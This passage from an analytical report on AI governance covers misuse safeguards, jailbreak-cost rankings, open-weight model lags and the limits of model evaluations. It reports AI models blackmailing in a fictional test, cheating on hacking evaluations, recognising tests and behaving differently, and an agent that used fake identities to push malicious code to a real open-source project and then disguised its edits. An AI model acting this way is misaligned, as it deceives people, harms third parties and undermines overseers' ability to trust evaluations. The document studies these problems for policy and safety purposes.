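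Governments would normally deal with uncertainty by waiting for better evidence. Bengio and colleagues say this is difficult with AI because capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. They call this the evidence dilemma. If a government acts early, it may adopt measures that do not work, or that do harm, and then find them hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm.

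The UN panel describes an "evidence challenge" in which policymakers need scientific evidence to govern AI, but it may be too late to act by the time that evidence is clear. Unlike the evidence dilemma, this covers only the risks of waiting, not those of acting too soon. Both support premise 3, because evidence is one of the things that arrive more slowly than capabilities. Both also depend on premise 4, because a late start would be only a nuisance if people could easily undo the harm.

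Acting too soon can produce rules that become outdated. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. That was a reasonable marker when models improved mainly by getting bigger. Since then, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer when they answer. Smaller models can now do what once took larger ones, so the threshold has become a less reliable guide to danger.

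The usual answer is to write rules that are easy to revise, and the AI Act lets the Commission change that threshold. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a better precedent. Governments signed it before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, began with modest cuts, and tightened them repeatedly as the evidence improved. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) also draws on the ozone case, where scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. The paper argues that early AI policy should aim first at producing evidence, since a government that demands evidence before it acts may never get it from companies that have no duty to collect it.

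This reply works well for rules that make developers report incidents or allow outside testing. If such a rule turns out to be unnecessary, it has mostly just created extra paperwork. The reply is weaker for rules that ban or delay a model, because people also lose the model's benefits. Political opposition can also make any rule hard to pass or amend. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a compromise that some companies and governments were already developing, in which a new sign of risk triggers measures agreed in advance. They decide early how to act, and most of the burden comes later, if at all, but the compromise fails if the tests miss the sign.

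Critics of premise 4 point out that large failures often follow small ones. OpenAI learned from the break-in at Hugging Face, which did fairly little harm, and overhauled its response system afterwards. But people can learn this way only if the small failure comes first and somebody notices it. A large epidemic may come without a small one before it, and a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them once the danger becomes clear. Premise 4 does not apply to fraud, ordinary break-ins and most faults in commercial products, where trial and error is likely to remain the main way that people improve their defences.

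### Markets, liability and defenders

Premise 2 concerns whether present protections would hold. Many sceptics say these protections will improve without much help from governments, because customers avoid unsafe products, courts make careless firms pay damages, and defenders get the same AI as attackers.

Market pressure works best when the people harmed are the customers. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where companies with poor safety records have tended to fail. But the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus are mostly not the developer's customers, and the attacker may be. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, note that several leading AI chief executives publicly called for a slower pace of development in September. These executives could slow down their own companies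 now, so their call for everyone to slow down suggests that they expect to lose ground to competitors if they act alone. They may also favor common rules because such rules can benefit the firms already ahead.

Liability should fix part of this by making developers pay for harm to outsiders, but it is limited by what the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. A firm cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a harm that would cost many times its assets. Victims also have to show that a particular model contributed to the damage, which is difficult if the attacker used several models or ran one privately. Liability is therefore likely to work better for a faulty business agent that deletes a database than for a pandemic.

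The argument from defence is the strongest of the three, at least for software. A company can use an AI model to find flaws in its own code before release, and unlike most attackers, it has the full source code and the authority to change it. Earlier automated tools for finding flaws helped defenders. But in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues were uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Small organisations with old systems may never install the repairs. Success in cybersecurity would also be weak evidence that defenders can succeed in biology, because nobody can repair the human body as quickly as a program.

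Premise 2 has no single answer, because "present protections" covers misuse safeguards, tests, company thresholds, audits, standards, laws and emergency plans. Each does a different job and fails in different ways, so each needs its own evidence. For example, a conclusion about a model that copies itself to rented computers does not establish whether a filter will refuse questions about pathogens, or whether an auditor will catch a developer's false claim.

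## Misuse prevention: how safeguards work and where they fall short

Developers can try to prevent misuse by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with a separate program, restricting who gets access, and guarding the weights against theft. Each measure stops some attackers, but others can get around it.

### From the training data to the server room

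A model trained without detailed material on dangerous pathogens can reveal less about them, however someone asks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, tested this idea by training language models from scratch on data without material related to biological weapons, then trying to teach them the missing material. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments). AISI reports that removing the data can be more than ten times as effective against such tampering as defences added after training. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, such as through a search tool. Removing data therefore works best for knowledge that an attacker would struggle to find elsewhere.

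Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests on many subjects by showing it many examples and rewarding it for declining them. The knowledge stays in the model, though, and the learned tendency to refuse may fail when a request looks unlike the examples. Anyone who has the weights can also train the tendency away cheaply.

Several developers add classifiers to their models. These are separate programs that check the request, the answer or both, and block what looks dangerous. An attacker then has to get past both the model and the classifier, which have learned different things. When someone finds a way around a classifier, the developer can retrain it quickly without changing the model. Classifiers tend to be specialised, so a company with an excellent one for biology may have nothing comparable for hacking.

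Developers can also control who uses the model by closing suspicious accounts, checking customers' identities, and reserving the riskiest abilities for vetted organisations. These checks depend on how well the company knows its customers, and in June 2026 Anthropic could not reliably sort its users even by nationality. The same model may also be available on several platforms with different protections. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, therefore recommends that developers report separately on each major way of accessing the model.

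Classifiers and account checks work only while the developer controls the weights. Protecting the weights means limiting which employees can reach them, watching for large transfers out of the network and, at the strictest level, building data centres that could withstand the most capable state hackers. A company has to plan this level years ahead because it affects buildings and hardware, so it is the most likely of the five protections to arrive late.

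### How much protection is enough

Expert testers eventually break almost every safeguard, so a better measure of quality than whether anyone can break it is how much money, time and skill a specified attacker would need to do so, and how much risk of getting caught they would face. The safeguard is adequate if this is more than the attacker can manage or will accept. One that takes a specialist a week to defeat may be adequate against a lone novice but useless against a foreign intelligence service.

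The number of attempts matters as much as the strength of the safeguard. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%. A developer could then accurately report blocking 93% of attempts, even though an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, however. An alert developer would also close the account long before the fiftieth attempt, which is a good reason to combine classifiers with account checks.

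Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, a technique for getting past safeguards, other attackers can use it with little effort until the developer blocks it. An assessment of a safeguard should therefore include how quickly the developer finds and blocks new jailbreaks.

Developers have no agreed method for judging how well safeguards work. GovAI has outlined "safeguard levels" that would classify releases by the kinds of attacker they can withstand, but it found that current evaluations mostly test the model's own safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example using a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

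### What testers have found

AISI's staff pose as attackers and try to extract answers that a company's policies forbid. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes two years of this work. The testers found a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. The answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

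The same tests showed that safeguards can improve quickly. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. That is still only about a day's work for an expert, though AISI expects a novice would need far longer. A model that complies is also not necessarily dangerous, since its answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

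AISI found a forty-fold improvement between two models on one of the best-defended subjects, but much less progress elsewhere. Some recent systems could be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, and some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The effort a company had put into its defences mattered most, which suggests that much of the remaining gap depends on spending and priorities.

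In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Hacking had previously been one of the more weakly defended subjects, so six hours may be progress, though the models and attacks differ too much for a close comparison. Automation also makes hours of expert effort a less reliable measure of safeguard strength, because attackers can increasingly replace expertise with computing power.

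In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker with its tools would have to spend, in dollars, to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. Its researchers ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models under identical conditions. The harmful requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

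| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $24 for cyber; $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |

These results are compatible with AISI's, since FAR.AI's researchers tested known kinds of attack and held some back, while AISI's experts invent new ones. A model may survive the first test and fail the second. The dollar figures also assume a low-effort attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. A beginner would first have to build something similar, which takes time, but an expert could do much better than the toolkit alone. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The comparison is most useful for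 ranking the four models, since all faced the same attacks and the best and worst differed by more than a hundredfold.

Every weakness that FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Its researchers used this finding to create the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. They suggest that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. The standard is easy to justify because no company can say that meeting it is impossible when a competitor already does. But it cannot require more than the best companies already provide, so it would leave out any attack that no developer can stop.

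### The weakest capable model

FAR.AI concludes that the security of the whole ecosystem depends greatly on its weakest models. Breaking the safeguards on the four models it tested cost at least $7,000 on average, but an attacker who can choose between them would pay only $58, the cost of breaking xAI's. If Anthropic and OpenAI made their models twice as expensive to break, the average would roughly double, but the minimum would still be $58. xAI could raise that minimum just by matching Google's safeguards.

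This is a good argument, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that attackers know which model is weakest or are willing to search for it. Some will give up after a few refusals, and others will search so conspicuously that someone notices them. A public ranking makes the search easier, although it also puts pressure on the lowest-ranked companies.

Safeguards on the most capable models matter less when a less protected model is good enough for the attack. Almost any model can write a convincing fraudulent email, so strong safeguards on the best models do little to prevent that. Far fewer models can find and exploit new flaws in well-defended software, so the safeguards on those few matter a great deal. Protection against a given attack therefore depends on which of the models capable of it is easiest to misuse, and this changes over time as cheaper and less protected models catch up.

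AISI similarly concludes that safeguards on the leading models cannot keep an ability from malicious actors indefinitely, because the cost of building a model with that ability keeps falling. But safeguards can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders have the ability and most attackers do not. Defenders can use this time to repair software or, against biological threats, to improve screening of synthetic DNA orders.

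### Open-weight models and the length of the buffer

Open-weight models largely determine how long this buffer lasts, because users can remove their safeguards and developers cannot recall the models. AISI found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models barely hindered its testers.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The testers used 70 short hacking tasks as well as cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One range had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

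| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the range, where it fell short of a lesser Claude model that was seven months older. But a long run there cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can accept a lower success rate may prefer the cheaper model and try more often.

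The estimated lag applies only to hacking, and AISI warns against extending it to other abilities. The ranges also had no active defenders, so success there does not mean a model could breach a well-protected company. A later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, was more reassuring. The Chinese company Moonshot's open-weight model remained well behind the leading American systems, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

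On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the next version of Kimi, released in October, matched a closed model from June on three new cyber ranges, though neither completed the hardest range. Kimi's lag behind closed models had stayed roughly the same, but its hacking abilities were now much more serious because closed models had made some of their largest jumps in hacking that spring.

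Moonshot had tried to limit this by removing cyber-related material from the model's training text and from the environments in which it learned by trial and error, while keeping general coding skills. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

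The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for the previous Kimi model. The removal therefore eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement. Removing data is probably less effective for hacking than for biological weapons because a model needs many of the same skills to repair a program as to break into it. Moonshot also had limited influence over which other models attackers could use. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than Moonshot's model.

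Moonshot's restraint would matter more if its competitors shared it. Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model and then give it away, so an agreement among them would need few signatories. They would need a way to check that the skills had been removed and that users could not easily restore them.

### Biological tools outside the big companies

The companies on FAR.AI's leaderboard all have some safeguards, but most specialised biological AI tools, which scientists use to predict protein structures or design new proteins, have none. *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications*, an analysis of Bengio and colleagues' report by the British think tank BISI, cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguard.

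Many of the other 97% could do little harm, so not all of them are gaps. But among the highest-performing tools, 23% had a high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source. About one in seven of the best tools was therefore both potentially dangerous and open to anyone.

Until recently, a shortage of skilled people offered some protection against biological misuse. Chatbots could help novices with general knowledge, while biological tools mainly helped experts do more. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black) argues that AI agents that write software could narrow this gap between novices and experts by helping people modify biological tools or build their own. If so, restricting access to a tool will protect less than it used to, especially when its makers have published how it works.

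Removing dangerous training data is one of the few safeguards available to makers of open biological tools. In October 2026, AISI found that this reduced dangerous abilities in open-weight protein models and left useful ones mostly intact, but the effect did not necessarily survive further training by a user. *Deep Ignorance* reported a more encouraging result for language models, but toolmakers should not assume that results for one type of model carry over to the other.

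### The cost to everyone else

Stronger safeguards also block people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose that one in 100,000 questions about biology is malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of 10 million questions, it would block 95 of the 100 malicious ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. For each malicious question it blocked, it would also block more than 1,000 harmless ones, many of them from students, doctors or scientists.

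A model that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score, so a score for harmful answers is of little use without one for needless refusals. Scale Labs, which tests AI models, publishes both side by side. GovAI makes a similar recommendation and also proposes giving vetted scientists fuller access, with extra oversight to compensate for the weaker restrictions. That would help a researcher at a large university more than one at a small, unvetted laboratory.

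Researchers who test safeguards usually break a developer's rules by trying to obtain a harmful answer, even if they only want to report the weakness. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, describes inconsistent reporting channels, secrecy agreements and uncertain legal protection. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, so he knows the problem well but also has an interest in how developers solve it. The problem matters regardless, because a researcher who fears a lawsuit may not report a jailbreak, and the developer then cannot fix it.

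Open-weight models have benefits that the misuse results don't measure. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, adapt it to its own work, and rely on it to stay available. Anthropic's customers could not rely on that in June, when they lost access to two models within hours of a government order. Moonshot points out that open models can help organisations find flaws in old software that gets little attention. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

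Delaying the release of the weights would preserve nearly all of these benefits. A developer can first offer a model through its own service, watch how people misuse it, and let defenders use it to find and repair flaws before publishing the weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it planned to publish the weights only 12 days after launch, which is less time than many organisations take to install a software update.

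## Risk assessment: what tests of a model can and cannot show

Whether 12 days is long enough to hold back a model's weights depends on what the model can do. Developers and governments find this out mainly by running evaluations. However, they use the word "evaluation" for at least four different activities, and people often treat a reassuring result from one as if it came from another.

### Four activities with one name

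An ability test measures whether a model can do something, such as exploit a software flaw or answer a question about virology. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model's score is a lower bound on its ability, because a model that completes a task can do at least that much. A failure is weaker evidence than a success, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools.

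A tendency test measures what a model does when it has a choice. In a 2025 example, Anthropic's researchers gave models a role in a fictional company and let them discover that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. Models from several developers often resorted to blackmail. Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, explained in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the researchers had closed off other options until the harmful one was the best way for the model to reach its goal, though it could always accept being replaced. Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible under pressure, but it doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, said the team had been very open about this.

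An uplift trial measures how much an AI model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly give some participants a model and others only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do. This kind of test comes closest to showing whether a model helps a criminal, but it is slow and expensive.

A full risk estimate also needs evidence from outside the model about who might want to cause the harm, how likely they are to try, what else would stop them, and how many people they would hurt. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws on an international safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, but an ability score doesn't measure either one.

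METR's frontier risk report, summarised in METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), provides part of a full estimate. It covers AI agents used inside AI companies and draws on those companies' information about how they use them. METR found that the agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary. A coding score would not have shown these weaknesses, which matter because an agent would need stealth to sabotage its developer unnoticed.

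### How a score becomes a claim about risk

According to *Declare and Justify* (2024), evaluators turn the results of threat modelling into proxy tasks, which stand in for harmful acts that nobody can safely test. They infer from a model's score on these tasks whether it could cause the harm. To judge whether the next model could, they have to extrapolate.

The list of harms that threat modelling produces may be incomplete. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that companies' published frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries often use one called STPA. They map who or what controls each part of a system, then ask what would happen if each instruction were given late, wrongly or not at all. No method can guarantee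 a complete list, but a systematic one makes it easier for outsiders to see what a company has left out. A list of only human attackers, for example, would have omitted the Hugging Face intrusion.

Testers may also fail to get the model's best performance, a problem known as weak elicitation. A tester who gives a model ten minutes and no tools learns little about what the model could do for an attacker with a week and a full set of hacking tools. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools or better prompts. Most techniques improved test performance more than training the model with five times as much computation would have, and they usually cost less than 1% of the original training cost.

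The same techniques can make a test result outdated after release. Customers connect the model to new tools, the developer updates it, and users of an open-weight model can retrain it. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the other systems it interacts with. A test result therefore applies to one version of the model in one setup, and evaluators need to repeat the test when either changes.

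Proxy tasks can make a model look more capable than it is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, which is often poorly specified and involves other people. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect on scores, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

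### Expert answers, novice hands

Biology provides the clearest example of a gap between a test score and real harm. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, covers practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 correctly answered about 44%. By December 2025, according to MLex (2025), AISI had found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology. These comparisons do not establish that a novice with one of these models could do much of what an expert can.

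In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices with biology work in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people, 81% of them undergraduates, to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants had up to 39 sessions to complete tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

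The trial was careful in several ways. The researchers registered their main comparison in advance, and the two groups had similar backgrounds. The main analysis counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not having finished, so neither group could look better by losing its weakest members. Only four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

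But so few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completion. A trial of this size would have had an 80% chance of finding a significant difference if AI had raised the completion rate from about 7% to about 22%. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture (keeping cells alive outside the body), 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly reduced the novices' chances or more than doubled them.

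The participants also differed from the people a government would worry about. Half were in biological fields, although 84% scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of laboratory experience. None had a terrorist group's motive, money or time. The trial tested novices, so it does not estimate how much a trained biologist would gain.

There is good evidence from the written tests that models have expert knowledge and can apply it to a problem on paper, and from the trial that mid-2025 models did not reliably turn novices into competent virologists within one summer. Together, these results suggest that much of the remaining difficulty lay in practical skill, which a written test does not measure. They do not settle whether current models give dangerous help, because the models in the trial were several generations old by late 2026.

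### Tests that models have outgrown

Ability tests are quicker than trials, but they become less informative as models improve, because a test that a model almost always passes can't distinguish that model from a much better one. In the title of METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the interval was wide because the model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, few of which were very long. An official who wanted extra protections for any model with a horizon above 24 hours could not have told from this estimate whether Claude Opus 4.6 needed them.

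Harder tests are expensive because testers must measure how long the tasks take people. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, not counting task design. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the open-ended tasks METR added in November. Open-ended tasks may stay useful for longer, but the results depend on human judges, who are slow and may disagree.

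New tasks can also change the measured trend. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, partly because the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's graph shows both as tenfold gains. These problems make a single model's horizon a poor basis for a precise rule.

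### Cheating

A model may also score highly by finding a way round the task. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on hacking tests in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. AISI counted it as cheating if the model broke the rules or went outside the task's scope to reach the flag. Some models searched the internet for solutions, some attacked machines other than the target, and others probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer.

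All five models attempted to cheat. Constantin (2026) gives each model's rate over 475 runs in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Circumstances can matter too. In one case AISI accidentally set an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure.

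Asking a model whether it cheated does not work well. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. Reading their written reasoning is also unreliable, since they often cheated without mentioning it. AISI used a second AI model to review the runs and checked its results against examples of cheating that people had found. This method can still miss cases, so the true rates of cheating may be higher.

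AISI's staff also read the transcripts behind its published ability results, and they know of no successful cheating that inflated those results. But reading transcripts takes time, and testers often have little of it before a release. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes the same problem at CAISI. Cheating makes a run less useful as an ability test, but the run can still be a good tendency test because it records what the model did when it had a rule to follow and a reason to break it.

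A model could also deliberately do badly on a test to seem harmless. METR checked for this when it assessed GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident. AISI's results from a year later make reviews of a model's reasoning less reassuring, because they include many actions that did not appear in the tested model's reasoning.

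### What a thousand clean tests establish

Suppose that testers have fixed all these problems, run a model 1,000 times and seen no dangerous behaviour. They still cannot conclude that the behaviour never happens. If the model misbehaves in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, they set this chance equal to 5%:

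(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Bringing the upper bound down to one in a million would take 3 million clean tests.

The true failure rate may be far below the upper bound given by 1,000 clean tests, or even zero. Testers have good reason to expect a low rate if they know that a similar model has been widely used without trouble. But the tests alone cannot establish that the rate is below the bound, and even a very low rate can mean many failures for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

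The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a tester writes 50 scenarios and makes 20 small variations of each, the 1,000 results may contain little more information than 50 independent ones, in which case the bound would be closer to 6%. The bound also applies to the average rate, so it gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for the rare prompt that works.

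### When the model recognises the test

The 3/n calculation fails if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would with a customer. Then only the tests it mistakes for real use give any information about its behaviour with customers.

| Tests recognised, out of 1,000 | Informative tests | Highest plausible failure rate in use | Failures per million uses |
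|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 900 | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 990 | 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| All | 0 | No limit | No limit |

All five rows describe the same perfect score. In the last row, a model that misbehaved every time a customer used it would still pass every test. Running more tests wouldn't help in that case, because the model would recognise those as tests too.

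Developers have reported this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. If those were the only tests it recognised, the bound from 1,000 clean tests would rise from 0.30% to just 0.34%. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that awareness had been improving its results.

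The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, described a more serious case. The evaluator Apollo Research found no egregious misbehaviour in early versions, but the model's outputs often expressed suspicion that it was being tested. Apollo therefore thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments, and it declined to give a formal assessment.

Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same way regardless. It can also make a model behave worse, because a model that believes a scenario is fictional may do things it would refuse to do to a real person. Evaluators therefore cannot correct a score just by assuming the model was on its best behaviour. They can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use, and keep watching the model after release. However, a realistic test of a dangerous ability has its own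 risks.

### A test that reached real people

In late July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It wanted to know what a capable human attacker could achieve with the models, so it gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' classifiers for cyber misuse. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

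The investigators found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said some attempts had come close to succeeding.

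Nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, and one involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35. The other five models had 44 runs between them, all clean. By the 3/n rule, their failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, even if the five models were equally safe. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the coding platform GitHub that later agents found and used.

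The rates cannot be applied to ordinary use. AISI tested the models with open internet access and without cyber classifiers, a combination the public does not get, and in some runs its instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task within its limits. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain the misbehavior. AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people and could not be certain. If the agent thought they were fictional, the incident is weaker evidence that it was willing to deceive, but a stronger reason to isolate tests from the internet.

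AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as capabilities advanced. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening controls on internet access, adding real-time monitoring, and changing how it designs tests. For about two months, Britain therefore did less testing of cyber capabilities, which were advancing faster than any others that year.

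### Tests that changed a release

Defenders of evaluations can reply that imperfect tests have still changed what companies do. In 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding serious software flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reports that this led the White House to rethink its hands-off approach to AI, and that CAISI then began a new programme of voluntary evaluations. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* also says that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and inform companies' release decisions. The Mythos decision is better evidence, because in the factsheet a government is describing the value of its own institute.

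The reply is sound, since a test does not have to measure risk precisely to prevent harm. If a model finds serious flaws in software that people depend on, the developer can act without knowing the exact probability of an attack. Weak elicitation would not matter much either, because better elicitation could only reveal a more capable model. But the Mythos decision was based on what the model had done. A developer whose tests have found nothing dangerous has a harder decision, because it must judge whether it tested thoroughly enough.

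## From test results to decisions: thresholds, risk tolerance and company safety frameworks

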